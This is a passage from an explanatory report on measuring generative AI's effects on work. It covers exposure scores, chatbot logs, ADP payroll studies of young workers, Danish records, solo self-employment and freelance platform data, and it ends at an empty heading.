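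Exposure scores only partly predict adoption. Depending on the score, they explain 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations and 7% to 44% of those between activities. Clerical workers use AI less than would be expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Adoption is higher than predicted in some jobs where workers have a lot of autonomy.

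A gap between exposure and adoption doesn't prove that the rating is wrong. An employer might ban AI even though it could halve the time a task takes. People may also use AI for a task that would still count as E0 because it saves them only a few minutes. In some jobs, adoption may catch up with exposure, since Bick and colleagues find that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks.

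The sample is small for a survey of detailed occupations. The researchers' comparison with the CPS includes 13,920 employed respondents, which would be about 16 per occupation if they were spread evenly over the 867 occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification. With 16 respondents and a true adoption rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so some of the differences between small occupations could be due to chance.

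### Why the logs and the survey disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Some disagreement is expected because logs count conversations and the survey counts workers. A programmer who starts fifty chats a day appears fifty times in the logs but once in the survey.

Much of the rest seems to come from how software matches conversations to tasks. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose, such as drafting a legal document. The software has the text of a chat but usually not the person's occupation. When a lawyer pastes in a paragraph and asks for clearer wording, the closest match may be "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations end up in that category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it.

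Other generic categories, such as gathering information and designing computer systems, also contain too many conversations. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues suggest using logs to measure broad activities instead. Writing is the most common use at that level in both the ChatGPT data and earlier rounds of the survey.

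This also complicates Yin and Ogut's correction. If a teacher asks Claude to write a short program, the software may count the conversation under a computing occupation. The 32.3% share for computer and mathematical occupations measures conversations that resemble computing work, which may come from people in many jobs. Yin and Ogut respond that both Claude channels use the same matching software, so its errors should affect them similarly. That may not hold if a company's automated requests are easier or harder to classify than a person's chats.

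### Which tasks and workers are still missing

All three kinds of repair still depend on O*NET's list of tasks, and two of these three examples leave out the self-employed:

| Repair | Source of tasks | Workers in the analysis | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouchel and colleagues' new ratings | O*NET | Employees' jobs in the OEWS | Excluded |
| Yin and Ogut's corrected log scores | O*NET | Wage and salary workers, with weights from the OEWS | Excluded |
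| Bick and colleagues' survey | O*NET, ten activities per worker | Employed people aged 18 to 64 | Included, by main occupation |

All three sources miss tasks that O*NET omits, but in different ways. In the new ratings, such a task gets no label. In the logs, the software assigns the conversation to the nearest listed task, which inflates that task's count. In the survey, workers never see the task, so they can't report using AI for it. Bick and colleagues found that the mix of tasks in their survey resembles what O*NET would predict, but that comparison can't reveal tasks missing from O*NET.

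Chatbot logs include freelancers' conversations, but Yin and Ogut's correction compares usage with employee counts, which exclude freelancers. Suppose freelancers make up 28% of an occupation's workers and 7% of all workers, and use the chatbot as much as employees do. Employee data then understate the occupation's share of employment by about 23%. The occupation looks overrepresented on the platform, so the correction lowers its score too far, to about 0.39 when its true exposure is 0.50.

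The survey covers self-employed people more fully because its sample matches all employed people in the CPS. But it asks each person about only one occupation. A food courier who also translates would see ten delivery activities and have no way to report using AI for translation. The researchers also drop about 4% of employed respondents because none of the suggested occupations fits their work. Data annotators and others in new jobs may be overrepresented in that group, and weighting the remaining answers by occupation can't correct for their absence.

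A few projects start from a different task list. TaskNet uses worker interviews, and *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* takes tasks from job adverts. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) rates tasks from a survey of workers' skills and combines the ratings with each person's own answers, so its scores can show differences between people in the same occupation that an average would hide. But a survey with a fixed list of tasks can still omit some of the work people do. Job adverts mostly describe posts employers want to fill, so they leave out much of the work people do for themselves.

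## What do payroll records show, and whom do they omit?

Payroll records show how many people each employer pays each month, so they come closer to measuring lost work than exposure scores and chatbot logs, which don't measure it. The most widely discussed payroll evidence comes from ADP, which Fortune (2026) calls the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

### What a payroll record contains

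Payroll records show whom a company paid and how much. ADP's records also include each worker's year of birth, base salary and, usually, job title. They don't list the worker's tasks or show whether the worker uses AI, and they end if the worker leaves for an employer that isn't an ADP client.

Payroll records are available quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported results in August 2026 from data that ran to June, whereas the official survey of employment by occupation takes three years to complete a cycle.

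Payroll records also cover many workers. ADP handles pay for firms with more than 26 million US workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on 3.5 to 5 million of them each month. If 8% of workers are aged 22 to 25 and are spread evenly over 800 occupations, a sample of 4 million contains 400 young workers per occupation, while a household survey with 70,000 employed respondents contains seven. The researchers found the Current Population Survey (CPS) too noisy for such small groups.

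### How the ADP study works

The study has four main steps:

1. Keep only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only their full-time workers under 70.
2. Give each worker an occupation. ADP's researchers have matched more than 7,000 standard job titles to codes in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC).
3. Attach the 2023 exposure score for that occupation (the GPT-4 version of beta) and divide the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.
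4. Compare the number of workers in each age and exposure group with the number in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Because of the third step, the study still depends on O*NET even though it uses payroll data. The headcounts are real, but the study uses an old estimate of what GPT-4 could do to classify jobs as exposed. If the score puts an occupation in the wrong group, its workers are counted in that group too. Random mistakes would make the groups look more alike than they are, while mistakes correlated with some other trend, such as falling demand for office work, could create a gap that has nothing to do with AI.

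Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures. With each, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from a quirk in one set of ratings, but the other measures also rely on O*NET's descriptions of jobs.

When the study converts ADP's job titles to SOC codes, it loses detail that could help with the problem of new occupations. ADP's titles include "search engine optimization specialist", which is much more specific than most SOC categories.

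Job titles are also missing for about 30% of the sample. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent occupation or, failing that, the next one on record. They say that their findings don't depend on this choice, which is true of the direction but not the size. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 12% with the gaps filled this way and by 8% with no filling.

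### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap came from their peers' employment growth in the less exposed jobs.

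Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. Because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left exposed jobs. Their departure rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

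The researchers also used Claude conversations to separate jobs where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from jobs where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first kind, but not consistently in the second. This is their most direct evidence that AI contributed to the decline, although it is subject to the problems of matching chatbot conversations to occupations. Base pay hardly differed between the exposure groups, but the pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

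### What happens when the researchers add controls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the relative decline at 13% in its first version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) and at 16% in its November 2025 version. Both figures control for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure does not, so it isn't directly comparable with them. Without that control, the gap was 15% in July 2025, which means it has widened by four percentage points in about a year, not the six suggested by comparing 13% with 19%.

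The researchers control for firm shocks by comparing exposure groups within the same firm in the same month. Suppose a consultancy with many exposed jobs loses a large client and stops hiring altogether. The freeze would look like an effect of exposure in a raw comparison, but it drops out of a comparison within the firm because it affects every group. However, if AI led the whole firm to hire less, the control would remove that effect too.

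The estimates with firm controls have weakened. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the first version's sample rules to the latest data, the relative decline for the most exposed group is about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed group is about 12% and remains significant. With looser sample rules, the declines are about 7% and 11% respectively, and both are significant.

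The researchers attribute some of this sensitivity to changes in how they process the data. In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they accept that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

Controlling for education also makes a large difference. In a panel of firms with records since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. In the larger panel that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the relative decline from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant.

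It is hard to tell which figure is better. Pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have hurt young graduates in ways unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

### Does the pattern hold outside ADP's clients?

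The sample has very few firms with under 10 employees, too many manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels. The main panel excludes firms founded after January 2021. Results are similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the panel, but this check mostly tests what happens when firms join or leave ADP, and very small businesses remain scarce.

A comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, gives a much smaller national gap. The table shows the change in young workers' employment from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed group minus the change in the least exposed:

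| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give similar results for the office-based industries where chatbots seem most useful, but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of that difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey to reflect immigration. Counting respondents without weights widens the national gap from 2 points to 5, still well below ADP's 13. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole, even if exposed young workers in professional services have fared as badly as they appear to have in ADP's data.

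Outside researchers can't examine the individual records because ADP's data are proprietary, but they can download the results by occupation, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month. ADP is a corporate member of the lab, supports it financially, and can review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

### What Danish records add

ADP's data don't show which firms use AI, and the firms are anonymous, so the researchers can't link them to outside information about adoption. As a rough substitute, they compared states and found the steepest falls for exposed young workers in the states where people use Claude most. But those states also differ in many other ways.

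Denmark has better data for this test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers in 11 exposed occupations about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of every employee's jobs, hours and earnings. About 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces answered the late-2024 survey, and about 43% of them said their employer encouraged chatbot use.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the release, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. That holds even for people who use chatbots every day or say they save more than an hour a day.

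Young workers' jobs have declined in several exposed Danish occupations too, much as in the United States. But workplaces that encourage chatbots did not cut their share of early-career workers any more than other workplaces did. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had cut by that much, the total effect would be:

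0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

In Denmark, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Adoption can therefore explain at most a quarter of that decline.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives stronger evidence about cause than comparing occupations, because it tests whether adopters behave differently. But a firm might stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, even if no one there uses a chatbot yet. If non-adopters did this as much as adopters, the comparison would not detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes as one possible explanation for the decline, along with the wider economy.

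The Danish data also stop in December 2024, when chatbots were less capable and the American gap was smaller. The job records cover only employees, so a Dane who switched to freelance work would disappear from them, as an American would from ADP's records.

Payroll data can't show when workers take on new tasks within the same job. In the survey, about 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers did promote it. Teachers, for example, now check for homework written by AI, including some who have never used a chatbot at work, but their title, hours and pay in the payroll file are the same as before.

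### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Based on this timing, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that the most likely cause of the later decline is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which totaled more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

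Headcounts can keep falling long after hiring slows, so a decline after November 2022 may have an earlier cause. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people, loses 4% of them each month and hires four replacements. In May 2022, the firms cut hiring to three a month and never change it again:

next month's headcount = 0.96 × this month's headcount + 3

Headcount falls to about 94 by the end of November 2022 and to about 87 a year later. A chart that starts at ChatGPT's release would show the second fall, even though ChatGPT did not cause it. The effect then fades, and between June 2025 and June 2026 headcount would fall by only about two. A single cut in hiring in 2022 therefore explains the early part of the ADP gap better than it explains the gap's recent growth.

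*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, points out that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point estimate unchanged. The control is imperfect because the sensitivity estimates it uses date from before 2020, mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

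Their 2026 paper uses earlier data to argue that the end of the pandemic boom doesn't fully explain the decline. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed group had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level. If the boom had merely been wearing off, the decline should have stopped at the old level, which it reached around November 2022. It continued for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates were falling.

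But Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the objection in the February reply. They report that once they add firm controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. That leaves the narrower claim that AI may have contributed from 2024 onwards.

Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make firms less willing to train beginners, but the results depend on the data. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on ADP's records, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work shrank.

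### Workers who leave the payroll but keep working

Payroll records can overstate a fall in work because they omit contractors. Suppose a group of firms cuts its staff from 100 to 90, and six of the ten who leave become contractors. Payroll records show a loss of ten jobs, although only four people have stopped working.

In general:

fall in payroll jobs = moves to independent work + moves to employers outside the data + people who stop working

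Payroll data measure only employment outcomes, not exposure to AI. In the ADP study, employment changed through hiring, so most of the people affected never had the job. A graduate who can't find a job at an agency and starts freelancing has no payroll record. Palagashvili (2026) makes this point about the ADP study in testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Workforce*.

The American Community Survey includes the self-employed, which allows a rough check on whether many exposed young people moved into freelance work. If they had, the national gap should be smaller for all workers than for full-time employees alone. It was 2.2 points for all workers and 1.9 for full-time employees, so there is no sign of such a move. With margins of error of three to four points, however, the survey could easily miss a modest shift, and the comparison ends in 2024.

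### The rise in solo self-employment

Palagashvili looked for the missing workers in two other sources. The first is applications for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number that a new business requests from the government. The Census Bureau flags applications that suggest the business will soon hire staff. Palagashvili counted the unflagged ones, reasoning that many come from people who plan to work alone.

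From the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, these applications rose by 26.8% in four exposed sectors: professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance. They fell by 0.4% in the comparison group of construction and wholesale trade. Applications in the two groups had moved closely together until the end of 2023. Applications from businesses likely to hire fell by 6.4% in the exposed sectors, so the growth did not come from a general boom in new companies.

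Business applications are an unreliable count of workers, because someone can register a business and never find a client, or run it at weekends while keeping a full-time job. The comparison with construction may also mislead, because construction depends heavily on interest rates. High rates may have held back new building firms while consultancies grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

The second source, the CPS, counts people. Solo self-employment (self-employment with no paid employees) rose by 20% in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–2023 and 2025, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Palagashvili chose these occupations with the Felten index, so this evidence also relies on O*NET's ratings.

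Work can leave payrolls without disappearing. Among management analysts, a group that includes many consultants, the share who were solo self-employed rose from 5.6% in 2022–2023 to 7.0% in early 2026. If the occupation had stayed at 1,000 people, that shift would have cut the number on payrolls or running firms with staff from 944 to 930, a 1.5% drop with no loss of work. Total employment in the occupation actually grew.

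The rise in solo self-employment is probably too small to explain much of the ADP gap. Suppose six in every 100 workers in exposed occupations are solo self-employed, close to the management analysts' starting share. A 20% increase would add about one person, while an 11% fall among the other 94 would remove about ten. New independent workers would account for roughly an eighth of the fall. Palagashvili's figures cover all ages, so the proportion could be higher among young people.

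All of this evidence is descriptive, as Palagashvili stresses. It doesn't show that AI caused the rise, or whether people chose self-employment or turned to it after losing work. AI can now do some of the research, drafting and design work for which a consultant once needed colleagues, so some people may have left good jobs to work for themselves. Others may have started freelancing because nobody would hire them. Both groups count as solo self-employed. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each person did before, whether they had looked for a job, and how their income changed.

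### How much contract work can a payroll company see?

Payroll companies have some records of contractors. Some firms, for example, use ADP to pay contractors as well as employees. Łukasz Below's *The gig economy*, a report from ADP's research arm, uses records on more than 24 million people at 1.1 million employers to count contractors and temporary workers. It defines temporary workers as employees who work for short spells, typically under six months.

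| 2024 | Temporary employees | Independent contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filled jobs in an average month | 8% | 1.8% |
| Share of everyone paid during the year | 21.8% | 2.5% |
| Median hourly pay | $15 | $25 |
| Average hours a month | 88 | 85 |

The monthly and yearly shares differ so much for temporary employees because many of them work only part of the year. Contractors earned slightly more per hour than the $23 median for all workers, but they worked about half of a full-time schedule.

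The average number of contractors in the monthly data rose from about 300,000 in 2019 to more than 450,000 by the end of 2024. Some of that 50% increase occurred because the dataset grew. As a share of all jobs, contractors rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, an increase of a little under 30%. Growth was fastest in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the increase.

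ADP's payroll records miss most contract work. Contractors made up 2.5% of the people paid in those records during 2024, whereas contract work of all kinds accounted for 11.3% of the workforce in 2023, according to tax forms. Firms can pay a freelancer's invoice like any other bill, without using a payroll system, and private households and foreign clients are even less likely to pay through one.

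Whether ADP has a record of someone, and whether that person counts in the study of young workers, are separate matters:

| Worker | In ADP's records? | In the study's main sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee of a long-standing ADP client | Yes | Yes, if the occupation is known |
| Part-time or temporary employee | Yes, if the employer uses ADP | No, but including them gave similar results |
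| Employee of a firm that joined ADP in 2023 | Yes | No, but including such firms gave similar results |
| Contractor paid through a client's ADP payroll | Yes | Unlikely, since most work too few hours |
| Freelancer who sends invoices | Usually not | No |
| Person paid in cash | No | No |

Researchers could use ADP's existing data to study some of the work that counts of employees omit. Each person in the records has an anonymous identifier, so researchers could check whether young people who leave exposed jobs reappear as contractors, and whether firms that hire fewer juniors pay more contractors instead. Age and industry are missing for some people, which would shrink the sample.

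Even then, the records would give only a partial account of each contractor's work. Among the contractors in ADP's data, 28% are paid for fewer than 40 hours a month. Some may have little work, while others may have several more clients who pay them outside ADP.

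## What do freelancing platforms show?

Freelancing platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr keep records of work that payroll data mostly miss. A client posts a job with a description, a list of skills and usually a budget. Freelancers bid for it, and if the client hires one, the platform also records a contract, a payment and perhaps a review.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
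| Post | The work a client wants and the proposed price | Whether anyone gets the job |
| Bid | Who wants the job and what they would charge | Work they look for elsewhere |
| Contract | That a client hired someone | Hours, if the price is fixed |
| Payment | What the freelancer earned on the platform | Income from other sources |
| Review | What the client thought of the work | Clients who leave no review |

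Researchers seldom have a platform's posts, bids, final transactions and freelancer details all together. Liu and colleagues (2023) obtained all four from one large platform for *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, but others have worked mainly with posts or public profiles.

### Why short contracts can reveal change early

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that employment statistics may be slow to show the effects of AI because employment contracts are rigid and most jobs combine many tasks. Suppose a company employs a writer who produces five articles a week, and AI takes over one of them. The writer stays on the payroll at the same salary. A client who buys five articles a week from freelancers can order four instead, and the platform's records show a 20% drop in orders almost at once.

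A quick fall in demand for freelancers may not last, since clients may try AI, dislike the results and go back to freelancers. Platforms also specialise in small, self-contained projects, which are easier to hand to a chatbot than a whole job. Freelance work may therefore fall earlier than employment, but it may also fall further than employment ever does.

### Early evidence on jobs and earnings

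Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the public profiles and job histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers who each worked in a single occupation. They compared writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less affected occupations, using data from January 2022 to April 2023. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, calculates:

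effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

This isolates the effect of ChatGPT only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They had followed similar trends before its release.

After the release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and its monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Similar losses among different workers at a different time make coincidence less likely.

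The 2% figure probably understates the loss of jobs. The chance that a freelancer in the writing group started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10% of its earlier level, and those who found work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these changes imply that the number of jobs started fell by about 14% (1 − 0.90 × 0.953). The 2% estimate is smaller because Hui and colleagues used a transformation of the job counts that gives a true percentage only when the counts are large, and most freelancers start no job in most months.

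A good record on the platform did not protect freelancers. Those with higher past earnings lost more work, although the evidence that top freelancers did worse is only suggestive. The researchers collected the profiles once, in April 2023, so anyone who had already closed an account is missing. If those people left because they had lost most of their work, the true fall was larger than the measured one.

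### Which posts disappeared

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) measures client demand by counting job posts. The researchers analysed about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. An algorithm grouped the posts by the skills that clients tended to request together. The comparison group was data entry, audio services and video services, which the researchers call "manual-intensive".

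| Type of work | AI release | Change in posts relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −10% |
| All three | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Graphic design | Image generators | −18% |
| 3D modelling | Image generators | −16% |
| Both kinds of image work | Image generators | −17% |

The engineering estimate is not statistically significant with the main method. With two alternative methods, the overall fall after ChatGPT's release is about 16% instead of 21%. The falls were larger in the kinds of work that people most often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which supports the idea that clients were replacing freelancers with the chatbot.

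The comparison group is imperfect because data entry and video editing are also done on a computer, so AI may have reduced demand for them too. In that case, the estimates understate AI's total effect. They overstate it if clients wanted more video for some unrelated reason.

Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, budgets for writing and coding work rose by 5.7% relative to the comparison group, and bids per post rose by 8.6%. Demirci and colleagues (2025) emphasise in the journal version of the paper that the remaining work was also more complex.

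### Winners and losers by skill

Broad categories can hide opposite trends. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million posts into 116 clusters of similar skills. With help from GPT-4o, they then labelled each cluster according to what ChatGPT could do when it came out:

- Substitutable (12 clusters): someone without expertise could use ChatGPT to do the work at similar quality.
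- Complementary (59 clusters): the work still needs an expert, but ChatGPT can at least halve the expert's time.
- Unaffected (45 clusters): ChatGPT saves the expert less than that.

Unlike an exposure score, the substitutable and complementary labels separate work that clients may stop buying from work that experts may simply do faster.

After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work. But posts for unaffected work rose by 17%, so the actual fall in substitutable work was smaller:

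1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89, or a fall of about 11%

Teutloff and colleagues calculate it as 7% because they add the two percentages instead of multiplying the growth factors. With either method, more than half of the gap comes from growth in other work, much as in the ADP payroll study.

Posts for complementary work as a whole showed no clear change, but individual clusters moved in both directions:

| Skill cluster | Change relative to unaffected work |
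|---|---|
| Writing "about us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about property | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| Writing blogs | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% |

Some clusters may already have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall result. The individual figures also show why the 20% to 50% fall in writing and translation that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give should be read as a fall in particular skills relative to other work, not in freelance work as a whole.

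Substitutable work fell mostly in projects of up to three weeks. Posts for beginners, intermediate freelancers and veterans all declined, which fits the finding by Hui and colleagues that a strong record did not protect writers. In complementary work, only posts for beginners fell significantly, by about 15%. This may be because AI helps companies' own junior staff do work that used to go to inexpensive freelancers.

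### Comparing ChatGPT use with Upwork demand

The data in these studies end in 2023, when chatbots were much less capable. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) provides newer evidence. Three of its six authors work at OpenAI and three at Upwork. OpenAI sells AI tools and Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI creates freelance work. The report also relies on the two companies' own data and doesn't give the total number of posts.

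They sorted about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's own categories of work. For each category, they then calculated:

AI intensity = share of ChatGPT conversations ÷ share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023

If people use ChatGPT in place of freelancers, categories with high intensity should lose share on Upwork and those with low intensity should gain it. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, 43 of the 63 categories fit this pattern. Of the other 20, six had high intensity but gained share, and 14 had low intensity but lost it.

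If the two measures were unrelated and each category had an even chance of fitting the expected pattern, about 32 would fit, so 43 is unlikely to be luck. The method may even hide some substitution, because both AI intensity and the later change in share depend on the share of posts in early 2023. If that starting share was unusually low for some category, both measures would be too high, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

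The ChatGPT data also include personal conversations. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech adds to the writing total, but might never have paid a freelancer. The data leave out other AI tools. Web development lost more share than any other category between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although it accounts for under 0.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations. Clients may be building websites with specialised coding tools instead of ChatGPT.

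### Why a rising share can hide a fall

Content writing is the clearest case of possible substitution. It makes up about 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. In the following year, their share of posts fell further, by almost a third.

Video and animation grew by about a third relative to Upwork as a whole, and by early 2026 it made up 10% of posts. This doesn't prove that clients posted more video jobs, because the comparison with content writing implies that total posts were falling. The two changes combine as follows:

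change factor for posts = change factor for share × change factor for total posts

With a one-third gain in share, the number of video posts depends on the total:

| Change in all Upwork posts | Change in video posts |
|---|---|
| No change | +33% |
| −10% | +20% |
| −25% | 0% |
| −40% | −20% |

On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, graphic design's share of the posts in their sample rose from 22% to 24% after image generators arrived, while the typical weekly number of design posts in each country fell by roughly 30%. A designer looking for work would have noticed the drop in posts more than the rise in share.

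### How AI changes the projects clients buy

Chin and colleagues also looked at the tasks within each post. A language model had generated more than 3,000 descriptions of activities from Upwork's service categories and past posts. The researchers used software and manual review to merge similar descriptions into more than 400 standard tasks. For example, a post for a promotional video might include the tasks of producing video, editing it and making motion graphics.

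A post counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. These posts contain an average of 3.35 tasks, compared with 3.19 for other posts. Pairs of tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI make up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in other posts.

In nearly 99% of these unusual pairs in AI-related posts, both tasks were already common on their own. A longer task list would not capture this change, because only the combination is new. A client may be asking one person for work that used to go to several specialists, whereas in the task chaining described earlier, AI performs several consecutive steps.

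AI-related projects also have larger posted budgets:

| Difference between AI-related and other posts | Before adjustment | Adjusted for category and month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | +70% | +52% |
| Posted hourly rate | +9% | +1.5% |
| Hours in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | not given | +41% |

The larger budgets seem to come mostly from larger projects, since AI-related hourly contracts involve 41% more hours at almost the same rate. If fixed-price projects also took 41% more hours, a 52% larger budget would raise pay per hour by only about 8% (1.52 ÷ 1.41). The hours figure covers only contracts with recorded work, while budgets and rates come from posts.

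The comparison doesn't show that adding AI to a project makes it more valuable, since clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to want AI. The 5% difference in the number of tasks is also a poor measure of the difference in the amount of work, just as O*NET's task counts are a poor measure of working time.

### How freelancers adapt

Some freelancers respond by looking for different work. In *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) studied how freelancers did this after ChatGPT's release. According to Chin and colleagues, the study found that exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although specialised skills made moving harder. For example, a translator can bid for a software contract but may not be able to do the work.

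Other freelancers try to learn new skills. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that freelancers use AI to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar subjects, but do not trust it as their main teacher. Rajpal, who also worked on that study, says in *From Producing to Validating* (2026) that freelancers increasingly learn to stay employable this month instead of building skills over several years.

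Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of the 16 expected other people to lose work, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or workers in other fields.

Hasan calls freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and clients offer less. One participant said his freelancing community once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for under five dollars, but that people now charged one to three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut others, then design templates and AI.

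Another participant described clients who offered less on the grounds that they could do the work with AI. An exposure score can't capture this, because a client's belief can lower the price even if AI would do the job badly. However, only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and most of the 30 were young students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews show how prices might fall, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

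These accounts seem to conflict with the higher budgets in Demirci and colleagues' data, but both can be true. Suppose clients post 50 jobs at $20 and 50 at $200, for an average of $110. Then half of the cheap jobs disappear, and the price of every remaining job falls by 10%:

new average = (25 × $18 + 50 × $180) ÷ 75 = $126

The average budget rises by about 15% even though every kind of job pays less. Hasan suggests testing for a fall in prices by tracking what clients offer for the same type of task over time.

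Another dispute concerns pay for correcting AI output. Rajpal, drawing partly on interviews, argues that clients produce a first draft with AI and then pay freelancers less to fix it than they once paid for original work. Fixing errors in fluent text or code can take a lot of skill, and it may leave freelancers less time to practise writing or programming. Chin and colleagues report higher budgets for AI-related work, but their category also includes building chatbots and producing AI video, so the average could be higher even if corrections pay poorly.

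Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that freelancers with standardised skills struggle most, while those with complex expertise can use AI to offer more. The growth in machine-learning work fits this view. The losses among highly rated writers suggest that expertise helps only if clients still need it, and that a good reputation may be worth little for work that AI can do.

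### From posts to paid work

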